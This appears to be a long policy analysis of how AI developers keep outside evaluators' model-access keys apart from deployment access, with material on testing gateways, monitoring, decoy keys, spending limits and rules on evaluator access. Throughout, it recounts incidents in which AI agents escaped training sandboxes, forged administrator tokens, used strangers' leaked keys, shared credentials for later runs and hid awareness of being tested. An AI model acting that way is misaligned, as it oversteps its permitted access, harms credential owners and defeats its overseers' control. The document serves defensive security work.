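The offline policy also has drawbacks. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI said in September that training requires many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. His objection applies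 more strongly to complete disconnection than to OpenAI's policy, which still allows some connections for running and monitoring experiments. Anthropic had also begun restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, so OpenAI was not acting entirely alone.

OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a run. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt any research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is designed to stop the output if the system itself fails. It could have greatly shortened the September delay, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when staff knew about the activity and let the run continue.

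Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through its newer monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The same reservation applies to this test. Staff would likely have had enough time to stop the run, but the replay cannot show that they would have done so.

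By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out different protections for different stages. Research relies on sandboxes, internal deployment relies on alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment relies on protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. Safety during research depends heavily on the sandboxes because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes, models in development may not yet have finished their safety training.

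### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the leaked keys

Axios reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Isolation failed in both companies' tests, since a properly isolated model could not have reached those systems. It is less clear whether credentials failed too, because a model with an open internet connection might have used a leaked password or only a flaw in the target's software, which require different remedies. Engadget includes Google among the companies with reports of AI misbehaviour, but that description is too general to classify.

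OpenAI disclosed another set of cases in September. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company published six accounts of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. They included models that used leaked API keys from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, put data in public places and got round network limits. The keys' owners had made the original error by leaking them, but OpenAI's training environment let its models use them.

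A model can misuse a credential without escaping containment. On 13 May, an OpenAI agent was allowed to use the web through a controlled service. While looking for a missing file, it tried a Hugging Face user's token that was already public. The network worked as OpenAI had set it up, but the token's owner had not given the agent permission to use it.

| Case | Isolation | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
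| OpenAI, 13 May | No failure, as the run had web access | Agent used a stranger's exposed token |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Failed through the package service | Shared login, exposed user credentials and cloud tokens within reach |
| Anthropic, disclosed by August | Failed, cause unclear | Unclear |
| Meta, disclosed by August | Failed, cause unclear | Unclear |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear |
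| OpenAI, leaked keys, disclosed in September | Failed in at least some cases | Models used leaked API keys |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Failed through the name service | No failure reported |

The July incident is the only one in the table with a detailed public account of both kinds of failure. It may also be unusual, since OpenAI said in its July update that it had found no other activity on that scale. It did find a small number of cases in which models used exposed credentials to enter individual accounts on outside services. Models entered four of those accounts in the Hugging Face incident and a few more during other evaluations.

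### A caller that looks for credentials

The thief who took METR's key apparently wanted free computing. OpenAI's agents looked for credentials because they might help finish a task, whether or not the task involved hacking. The first notes on the message board came from ordinary training exercises with missing files.

Tasks that the models could not solve seem to have made this more likely. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. Agents also worked longer on hard tasks, which gave them more chances to find the board and may explain some of the difference. A developer could reasonably remove impossible tasks or reward agents for stopping, as OpenAI now plans to do, but would still have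 to expect some searching.

The agents also posted the credentials they found on a board where later runs could pick them up. Some agents that saw the board declined to take part, but the credentials remained available to the others. Ending a run therefore does not end the risk from a key its agent has found. Staff also have to revoke the key and clear any storage that other runs can read.

An agent under test often has a command line and many hours to work, so an evaluator should assume that the agent can use any credential that is on its machine or that it can get from a service the machine can call. This is a good reason to keep model keys in a gateway, as METR does, and to give each run a credential that works only for that run and expires when the run ends.

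Agents can also bring in credentials from outside the evaluation, such as a customer's key that they find in public code. None of the published accounts describes a model using a found key to call another restricted model, but OpenAI's agents were in a position to do so and repeatedly tried keys they came across. The agent is already on the private network, so the evaluation gateway would have to stop such a call by checking the key itself.

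## Testing and monitoring the separation

If a gateway stops checking whether a key is for evaluation or deployment, it still works normally for every customer and evaluator. To find the fault, someone has to send a request that the gateway should reject.

### Sending every key to every endpoint

The basic test is to send each credential to each endpoint it must not open and record whether the server refuses. For the hypothetical developer with three keys and three endpoints, that means testing six wrong pairings. The tester should test the three correct pairings too, because an expired key or a broken server also causes a refusal, which would otherwise look like a pass.

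A fuller set of requests includes keys that should no longer work anywhere. Suppose the tester has a current, an expired and a revoked version of each of the three keys, and also sends requests with no key. Testing these ten kinds of caller on three endpoints takes 30 requests, of which only three should succeed. The requests without a key matter because the package service that OpenAI rebuilt in July issued tokens to anonymous callers.

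The set should also include forged tokens. According to OpenAI's technical report, in June an agent got a genuine refresh token, which software uses to renew access without logging in again. The agent submitted the refresh token with an administrator token it had forged. The forged token had an invalid signature, but the service returned a correctly signed version with administrator rights. The fault was in an old address for renewing tokens, so a tester who sent forged tokens only to the main address would have missed it.

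The tester also needs to send the requests from inside the private network, because a request blocked at the network's edge never reaches the gateway and so doesn't test it. They then need to read the gateway's log to see which check refused each request. The log is especially useful with a gateway like METR's, which returns the same error for a forbidden model as for one that doesn't exist, so a tester who sees only the error could mistake a misspelt model name for a successful refusal.

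A machine that runs these tests holds a working key to every environment, which makes it a good target for a thief or an AI agent. The keys should expire within minutes, and agents under test should not be able to reach the machine. The keys still need the same permissions as real ones, or the server may reject them for lacking permissions rather than for being used in the wrong environment. If each request asks only for a one-word answer, a request that wrongly succeeds does no harm.

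An outside evaluator can run only part of this testing, because it has only its own keys. It should also agree on the test with the developer first, since an unannounced attempt to use an evaluator's key on a restricted endpoint looks like an attack.

Access rules are mostly deterministic, so the same request under the same settings gets the same answer. Sending one wrong pairing a thousand times therefore shows little more than sending it once, and it leaves the other five untested. Repetition helps when a gateway runs on many servers. If one of 20 servers has an outdated list of permitted models and requests go to servers at random, a single request has a 5 per cent chance of reaching that server, and a tester would need 59 requests for a 95 per cent chance. Sending one request directly to each server takes only 20 requests and is certain to reach the outdated one.

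Configuration changes can alter the test results, so the developer should rerun the whole set of tests after each new checkpoint, public release, rebuilt service or edit to the list of models. OpenAI points out that gaps can also come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone not realising that a system matters to security. People are unlikely to think of running a security test after changes like these, so the developer should also run the tests on a schedule.

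### Confirming what answered

When a key works where it should, the tester still has to check which model and safeguards it reached. For each request, the server can log a hash of the weights, the configuration version and the safeguards that ran. Asking the model which version it is would be much less reliable, because a model can be wrong about itself.

The log records what the server was supposed to run, so it also helps to test how each endpoint behaves. The developer can set its classifiers to block a particular harmless phrase, then send that phrase to every endpoint. The deployed product should block it, and an evaluation configuration without classifiers should answer.

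A post on the personal blog rud.is (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that the company had not noticed earlier. The post is a reader's summary of the report. How much a test phrase would help depends on where the gap was, but a daily test along every route customers use takes almost no resources and could shorten such a gap from months to a day.

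Network settings need the same confirmation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, in the incidents the company reported in July, its models reached real systems through internet access that somebody had mistakenly left open in an outside organisation's evaluation environment. The models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic says it had been relying largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

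Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the test environment's configuration before each evaluation. By default, the environment should be able to reach only the model's API, and the API keys should be stored outside the environment. The evaluator should also have the model under test study the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. A person closely supervises this test, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic wants evaluators to test for escapes at length because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs, and a few attempts could easily miss a rare escape.

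Inside the company, Anthropic is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intends.

### What zero failures establish

If a system fails at random and passes every one of a set of independent tests, then with 95 per cent confidence its failure rate is below about three divided by the number of tests. For example, 300 tests without a failure put the rate below 1 per cent.

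This rule suits models, whose behaviour varies between runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to access the decoys in 56 per cent of tests. Astra, a later model, never did. OpenAI does not give the number of tests, as with its comparison of test and production settings. Zero attempts in 50 tests would be compatible with a true rate of almost 6 per cent, whereas zero in 1,000 would put the rate below 0.3 per cent.

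Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports similar figures for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. The model left an out-of-scope service alone in 99.93 per cent of tests without deployment safety instructions and in 100 per cent with them. If every test counts equally, the lower figure requires at least about 1,330 tests. If the perfect score came from about that many tests, the true failure rate with the instructions could still be 0.2 per cent, above the 0.07 per cent measured without them. The two scores therefore don't show that the instructions helped.

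Both sets of tests measure whether a model attempts forbidden access, not whether a gateway would refuse it. The rule of three is misleading for a gateway. It would allow a failure rate of up to 11 per cent for the 27 requests that the server should refuse in the example above, but it assumes a random sample, and those requests are not one. If the server refuses all 27, the tester knows that those requests fail from that location under that configuration. This is strong evidence if the list of keys and endpoints is complete, but it doesn't cover an endpoint that engineers forgot to list or a kind of request that the tester didn't think of.

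In OpenAI's timeline, for example, staff brought the rebuilt package service online on 6 July, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it returned errors. About 35 hours later, agents were on the internet through a separate flaw. A tester who had sent only those three requests would have reported that the route was closed.

### OpenAI's case for continuous testing

OpenAI argues that organisations should have their own AI agents continuously try to break their most important security invariants, which are rules that must always hold. One such rule would be that no customer key opens an evaluation endpoint. OpenAI says establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because production environments change quickly and people accidentally introduce gaps. Groups of agents can search for these gaps at machine speed, so they may find and use even one wrong setting in an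 otherwise sound environment.

The argument is convincing about how often to test, but less convincing about using AI agents for every test. An ordinary script can check a known list of pairings with fewer resources and sends exactly the same requests every time. Agents are more useful for finding routes that nobody has listed, such as the flaw in the token-renewal address. They also add a risk, because the developer would be running capable attackers near its most sensitive systems and would have to contain them.

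OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test research environments regularly. The tests will cover software, supporting services and configuration together, since a weakness in one may matter only when combined with a weakness in another. OpenAI is also moving from assessments by its existing security teams towards continuous, more autonomous attacks by agents. Much of this was still under development in August, when OpenAI said in a post on pacing development that it was investing in the automation.

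In its October post on securing the training environment, OpenAI says its testing agents found problems including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Help Net Security reports that agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined vulnerabilities to run code on the host computers, and that OpenAI used the findings to patch software and tighten network restrictions. Published failures like these are more informative than a statement that the tests went well, but they concern containment, so they don't show whether a restricted endpoint would accept the wrong key.

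Anthropic searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations for similar problems. In evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Because the review covered only what models happened to do, it could not reveal faults that no model had encountered.

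No developer or evaluator appears to have published results from testing whether evaluation credentials work on deployment endpoints, or deployment credentials on evaluation endpoints. METR says it carries out security testing and audits at least once a year, but it gives no results for tests of this kind. Companies may well run these tests routinely and keep the results private, since a list of unfixed failures would help attackers. Either way, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the separation works at any particular company.

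### Why misuse is hard to see in evaluation traffic

Testing can find a fault before anyone exploits it. Monitoring is supposed to catch the faults that testing missed and the use of stolen keys where they are valid. Monitoring is unusually difficult in the case of evaluators.

A provider can learn what is normal for most customers. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on Google's models. According to one of them, someone obtained their key in February and ran up $82,000 in two days. At that average rate, the thief would have spent the developers' usual monthly amount in just over six minutes, so even a crude alert could have caught the theft almost at once.

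An evaluator's use has no steady baseline. It may send almost nothing for weeks and then start thousands of runs on the day a checkpoint arrives. The content of its requests is also a poor guide, because a cyber evaluator asks for working exploits all day and a biology evaluator asks questions that would get a customer's account suspended. Any rule strict enough to catch a thief by volume or subject would also flag much of the legitimate work.

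Developers who remove safeguards can also lose the ability to detect incidents. Anthropic says the models in the incidents it reported in July ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July. A letter published by US Rep. Casar's office criticises the delay of roughly three months and argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

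That is a harsh inference, but Anthropic's explanation partly supports it. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works poorly for rare events. If a company reviewed 5 per cent of its transcripts and three runs had gone wrong, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of reviewing any of them.

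A developer can instead leave the classifiers running but stop them from blocking anything, as OpenAI did in its decoy tests for Astra. The evaluator gets the unfiltered model, and the developer still has a record of what the classifiers flag. In a cyber evaluation they would flag nearly everything, so the developer could rarely tell a tester from a thief by the subject of their requests. But the developer could still see from the record if someone started using a key issued for cyber tests to ask about pathogens.

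The monitoring also has to cover all the traffic. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Wider coverage takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI says its newer monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much as the models being monitored.

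### Logs and decoy keys

A developer can monitor where and when somebody uses a credential more easily than what they ask for. If each evaluation run has its own credential, the developer knows in advance that it should be used only in one environment, with one model and for a fixed period. A request from anywhere else, or after the run has ended, should raise an alarm however small it is. For this to work, the log has to record the credential, the calling machine, the endpoint and the checkpoint, but it doesn't need the text of the conversation. A developer that has agreed not to keep an evaluator's traffic could therefore still monitor the credential, if the agreement lets it keep those details.

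METR sends logs from most of its platforms to a central system, which applies rules for spotting compromised accounts and unauthorised access to data. The system escalates alerts that nobody has resolved after 12 hours.

Staff also need a rule for what to do after an alert. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a highest-priority alert unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Teams therefore have to justify continuing, which is sensible when the people on duty may not understand what they are seeing.

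With decoy keys, the developer doesn't have to decide what counts as normal use. A decoy looks like a real credential but opens nothing, and no employee or program has a reason to use it. The developer leaves it in a settings file or code repository and raises an alarm if anyone tries it at a gateway. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment, along with automated probes that check whether its controls still work, although it does not say whether the tripwires include keys.

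Agents may be easy to catch with decoy credentials, since they tend to try what they find. The OpenAI agent that found 14 Hugging Face credentials in July confirmed that the accounts had write access before sharing the credentials on the message board. If Hugging Face had planted a decoy among them, that check would have raised an alarm. In a test environment, though, a decoy can affect the evaluation, because an agent may spend time on it or recognise it as a trap.

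Decoy addresses might have caught the group that reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had registered a few unused names in its usual format, anyone guessing addresses could have tried one of them before finding the model. A decoy key would probably not have caught the group, because the group already had a working permission.

### Spending limits and usage alerts

The theft from METR in March involved credits worth $600,000 over 21 days, an average of about $28,600 a day. A spending limit of $5,000 a day, for example, would have kept the total to $105,000, even if nobody had noticed the theft for the full three weeks.

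The same cap would also have stopped any legitimate run that exceeded it. An evaluation that used $30,000 of credits a day would have reached the limit after four hours, perhaps with most of its tasks unfinished and a developer waiting for the results.

An alert doesn't interrupt legitimate work, but somebody has to respond to it. The table assumes that the thief used credits at a steady rate and that the alert came when use reached $5,000, a little over four hours after the theft began.

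| Arrangement | Value of credits used |
|---|---|
| No limit and no alert, as in March | $600,000 |
| Cap of $5,000 a day, theft unnoticed for 21 days | $105,000 |
| Alert at $5,000, key revoked 12 hours later | About $19,300 |
| Alert at $5,000, key revoked 30 minutes later | About $5,600 |

Responding promptly to an alert is more useful than setting a cap that nobody looks at. But if METR's ordinary work often uses more than $5,000 a day, staff would get the alert on many normal days and learn to ignore it. Basing the limit on each evaluation's planned cost would work better than setting one figure for the whole organisation. A researcher who expects to use $40,000 worth of model access in a week could get a key with a $50,000 limit for that week, while a key for small experiments might stop at $200.

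METR says that in March there was no way to put a spending limit on keys like the stolen one. Evaluators therefore depend on developers to offer limits, including on free credits.

Spending limits give little protection against a thief who needs only a few hundred dangerous answers. If an answer costs 50 cents, a $5,000 limit allows 10,000 of them. To catch such a thief, the developer has to rely on alarms triggered by where and when the key is used.

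### Reviewing access that should have ended

Keys and accounts often still work after the evaluation they were created for has ended, as the inactive account at Comet did. A reviewer can check every live credential against a list of current evaluations and ask who owns it, what it is for and when it should expire. The operator should revoke any credential that has no owner or is past its expiry date.

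If reviews happen every 90 days and evaluations end at random times in between, a forgotten key stays active for 45 days on average and for up to 90. Because reviews are this slow, they work best as a backstop, which is how METR uses them.

The reviewer should then try each revoked key on the endpoint it used to open, because a gateway that checks only a key's signature may still accept it.

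## Expert assessments and rules on evaluator access

The RUSI study of May 2026 identifies seven security risks that arise when developers let outsiders test closed models, including access that outlasts the evaluation. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, some individually and others in three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The experts included evaluators, security specialists, policy researchers and staff from frontier developers. The study does not cover testing by government regulators.

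### Seven risks and a matrix

Model theft is the risk that an adversary takes the weights or trains an imitation on the model's outputs. Capability reconstruction is the risk that an adversary learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one. Model manipulation changes the model itself, while a safety bypass gets around the safeguards without changing it. Accidental exposure can happen without an adversary.

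The study calls the other two, credential compromise and access persistence, cross-cutting because any of the rest can start with a working login. In credential compromise, an adversary obtains an evaluator's credentials, for instance by phishing, and uses them, perhaps to gain wider permissions. In access persistence, an evaluator's access stays active after the authorised period and an adversary exploits it.

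The study gives a good example of credential compromise. In 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Salesloft's Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large volumes of customer data. The study's example of access persistence is weaker. An Anthropic contractor had left a folder of guidance open to anyone, which is accidental exposure and has little to do with access continuing after a contract ends. Comet's inactive account would have been a much better example, but that incident happened five months after the study.

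The matrix rates each combination of access type and risk. A rating is high if the attack would be much harder without that type of access, medium if the access helps meaningfully, and low if it helps only indirectly. These are the ratings for the two cross-cutting risks.

| What the evaluator can reach | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Medium |
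| Model internals, read only | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | High |
| System prompts and settings | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Medium | Not applicable |
| Evaluation data and results | Medium | Not applicable |
| Tools and connected systems | Not applicable | High |
| Servers and computing hardware | High | High |

Some of the "not applicable" entries are hard to accept. According to the study, both risks amplify threats across every type of access, yet the matrix marks access persistence as not applicable to three types. A forgotten login that can still read a model's internals seems at least as bad as one that can still send prompts. The matrix also doesn't link credential compromise to tool and connected-system access, although that access includes API tokens and another table in the study makes the link.

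The matrix has no row for models without safeguards, which is a more serious gap for keeping evaluation and deployment access separate. A key that sends prompts to a helpful-only model falls in the same row as a key to the commercial product, and both are rated medium. A developer who used the matrix to decide how closely to guard each key would have to add that distinction.

### Controls for lost and forgotten credentials

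For each risk, Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls and name who is responsible.

| Risk | Developer | Developer and evaluator together |
|---|---|---|
| Credential compromise | Multifactor authentication, hardware security keys, least privilege | Security training, monitoring for unusual use, breach notification, shared security standards, an assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins |
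| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks of who has access, termination checklists, offboarding, contracts with end dates, a search for dormant accounts |

According to its summary, the study assigns controls to developers, evaluators or both, but its table assigns none to evaluators alone. That seems a mistake. The theft from METR in March began on a researcher's personal server, which the developer could neither see nor secure. Keeping keys off such machines is the evaluator's job, and calling it a shared job makes it easier for each side to assume the other has done it.

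None of these controls explicitly requires that an evaluator's key fail at a deployment endpoint, though least privilege implies it. The study also recommends limiting API endpoints to a defined evaluation task, which is closer to that requirement, but it does so to defend against capability reconstruction.

The authors describe their ratings as indicative and open to reclassification, and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their examples are real incidents, but not necessarily involving third-party evaluators. The matrix is therefore better evidence of what informed people worry about than of how often the threats occur. There is also a minor inconsistency in the number of access types, which is six in the study's summary and seven later on, while the matrix has eight rows.

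Google supported the project, but Hurel and colleagues state that the study's views are not necessarily Google's. The study shows little sign of leaning towards restriction, even though Google would have to grant the access in question. On the summary page, Hurel and colleagues recommend not letting security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation before they give any advice on controls.

### What AL1, AL2 and AL3 add

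The study uses Charnock and colleagues' scale of access, whose levels combine how much of the model an evaluator can inspect, how much the developer tells them, and how long they have. Each level includes the one before. The last column is an inference from the access each level gives, because Charnock and colleagues don't discuss separate credentials.

| Level | Access to the model | What the developer has to keep apart |
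|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers from checkpoints and helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | A permission for each version and each classifier setting |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, probabilities of output tokens, classifier responses | Permission to create new versions, and somewhere to store and delete them |
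| AL3 | Activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to classifiers | An interface to the model's internals that deployment servers don't offer |

At AL1, the developer must manage several versions of one model, and the controls for separate keys, addresses and networks handle most of this work.

AL2 adds a difficulty because fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) creates weights that didn't exist when the developer wrote its list of permitted models. An evaluator may deliberately train away a version's refusals to see what the model can do without them. If the developer also sells fine-tuning to customers, the evaluator's versions and the customers' versions could end up in the same catalogue, separated only by the permission list. Each experiment can leave behind another such version, which remains after the evaluator's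 key expires unless somebody deletes it.

AL3 exposes a model's activations (the values it computes while processing text), gradients (how a change to the weights would change its output) and logits (its raw scores for each possible next token). Customers rarely need any of these, so the developer can leave the functions that return activations and gradients out of its deployment software. An AL3 key would then give no access to either on a deployment server.

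The two papers define the levels differently. Charnock and colleagues put raw chain of thought in AL1, while the RUSI study puts it in AL2. The study includes the weights in AL3, but Charnock and colleagues leave them out and describe ways to give deep access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A contract that promised "AL3" could therefore mean either an interface that the developer can switch off or a copy of the weights that it can never get back. This ambiguity is a good reason for the common vocabulary that both papers call for.

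Evaluators get at least 20 business days of access under AL1 and AL2, and more under AL3. Developers have often allowed much less. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four weeks allow a better test than one, but a thief could also use a stolen key for four times as long, unless the evaluator works with short-lived tokens and renews them.

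### The dispute over depth

Apollo Research argues that tests using only prompts and answers are losing their value, because models increasingly recognise tests and may not say so. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which tools that read the model's internal state detected unspoken signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model stated such awareness at a rate of 0.8 per cent. Even if the tools misread some cases, an evaluator with only the text would probably have missed most cases of test awareness.

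Apollo wants evaluators to have, at minimum, access to raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, the relevant tools and versions with reduced safeguards. If a developer can make its model less aware that it is being tested, Apollo wants external evaluators to have an equivalent method. It also wants them to get whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo doesn't sell models, and it isn't neutral because such access would make its own work easier, but the evidence it cites comes largely from developers.

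Hurel and colleagues report that AI companies fear leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering, whether by criminals or by states. These fears have some basis. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and architecture. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong argument against handing out copies of a model, but a much weaker one against offering an interface that returns activations from a server the developer controls.

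Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers could offer AL2 today and that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Elsewhere they say that access this deep brings more significant risks than black-box access. The two statements are compatible only if the safeguards they recommend are in place and working, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that they may not be.

The objection about theft also covers two different worries. One is that a stolen key might help somebody build a weapon or attack a network. That worry already applies in full at AL1, where an evaluator can call a helpful-only model. The other is that outsiders might learn how the model works or, in the worst case, recover its weights, and this risk grows with the depth of access. A developer that gives out keys to helpful-only versions but refuses access to activations on security grounds is mostly protecting its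 design. It may have good reason to, but it should not present the refusal as a way to prevent weapons development or network attacks.

### Whether better separation permits deeper access

Apollo proposes running the most sensitive evaluations in isolated environments to address the security concern, but leaves the details to others. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also looks for technical safeguards that would let evaluators examine a model's internals remotely.

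Separating evaluation access from deployment access reduces the damage from a lost credential at every level of access. Suppose an evaluator's key returns activations from one unreleased model. A thief would gain little from the key if it worked only for that model, only from the evaluator's network and only for a day. The developer would be right to hesitate over a key that also opened its other models or lasted for months.

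Authorised evaluators are harder to guard against. They can record any activations they are allowed to read, and they can't unlearn how a model is built. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry such knowledge between them. Confidentiality agreements and limits on how much one evaluator can extract both help.

A developer can also reduce what leaves its servers. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model represents a test as a test could submit a small program that reads the activations and returns only a single score, leaving the raw activations with the developer. But the evaluator's program runs beside the weights, so the developer has to inspect and confine it. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer where two parties can combine secrets without showing them to each other, could help with this. According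 to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves still need to become more efficient for large computations, and they require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

### Testing on the developer's premises

Evaluators could instead travel to the developer and work on its machines. They would then not need to store a key to the model on a laptop or rented server outside the building, which rules out a theft like METR's. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use for such visits, including rooms for reading documents, escorts, background screening, accounts that shut off automatically, and a ban on wireless connections from visitors' own devices.

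This is probably the safest way to give AL3 access, but it replaces some risks with others. A visitor on the internal network may have easier access to other models and systems than a remote user, so the visitor's account needs tighter limits than an API key would. The developer also controls the building, the machines and the logs, and could see the evaluator's test questions and methods, so an evaluator might reasonably worry that the developer would train its next model to pass the tests.

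On-site testing also does nothing to contain the model. It protects against the loss of a credential outside the building, but an agent under test looks for credentials inside it. OpenAI's agents were already inside the company's systems when they escaped in July.

A small evaluator can't keep staff on site at several developers at once, and an evaluation may need thousands of runs over several weeks. It makes more sense to reserve on-site work for the few tests that need access to a model's internals and to run the rest remotely.

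### What the EU Code asks

The European Union's rules go further than most in saying what access outside evaluators should get. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those powers include requesting access to models, which would make the regulator another outside party whose credentials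 need managing.

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, covers evaluators before and after a model's release. Before release, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. Evaluators should get "adequate" access, including, where appropriate, access to activations, gradients, logits, chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

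The wording is firmer for access after release. Signatories will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The exception for similarly safe models also applies. A signatory can provide this access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights.

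This second duty makes separation more urgent than the Code indicates. It takes effect when customers are already using the model, so a signatory has to offer outside evaluators a version with fewer safeguards while the public uses the protected one, often on the same weights. Because the evaluators' access is free, if someone steals it, their use may never appear on a bill, as METR found in March.

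The Code accounts for some of the danger by requiring signatories to consider the security risks of deeper access and take appropriate measures. These measures may differ between the ordinary version of a model and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also have suitable information security. The Code bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests before release without the evaluator's express permission. This protects the evaluator's methods, but it means the developer must rely mostly on its logs of credentials and endpoints to detect a stolen key.

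Its security clauses are more general. Signatories commit to an adequate level of cybersecurity and define which attackers they intend to withstand. The listed measures include multifactor authentication, limits on account sharing, zero trust, encryption of the weights, a register of every place that stores them, sandboxes around models, and frequent attempts to break in to test the defenses. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

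The clause that comes closest to covering evaluators' keys says that signatories should explicitly authorise only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights through an interface, and check those permissions at least every six months. The text does not specify whether sending prompts through an API counts as such access. Even if it does, a key issued for a four-week evaluation that began just after one check could keep working for five months after the evaluation ended.

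### Whether any rule requires separate credentials

The Code's safety and security chapter does not require developers to keep evaluation and deployment credentials separate. Its clauses on network access mention only the separation of guest networks from the work network. A signatory could use multifactor authentication, authorise each person explicitly and review the access list on time, and still issue a single key that gives access to both the restricted product and the version without classifiers.

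The Code may still indirectly lead developers to separate evaluation access from deployment access. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the versions in use, how their safeguards differ, what access evaluators received and which security measures protect the model. After reading those parts together, an official could ask how the developer prevents a customer's key from giving access to the evaluators' version. Parts of the reports are confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether officials raised the question.

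Developers' own safety frameworks don't have to mention evaluators' keys. The Code calls for a "high-level description" of a company's measures, which METR (2025), in a template for such frameworks, interprets as covering security along with the other commitments on risk. Anthropic's instructions to outside evaluators are more specific. They cover where a key is kept and what the test environment can reach, but not which endpoints accept the key.

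American state laws don't settle how developers should separate evaluation access from deployment access. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights, and leaves the design of credentials to them. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the government intends it to contribute to an international standard for baseline security.

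The closest thing to a requirement to separate evaluation and deployment access comes from general security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which binds a developer only if the developer adopts it or a customer insists on it. Contracts between developers and evaluators may well go further and require that access keys for one environment not work in the other, but the parties rarely publish them.

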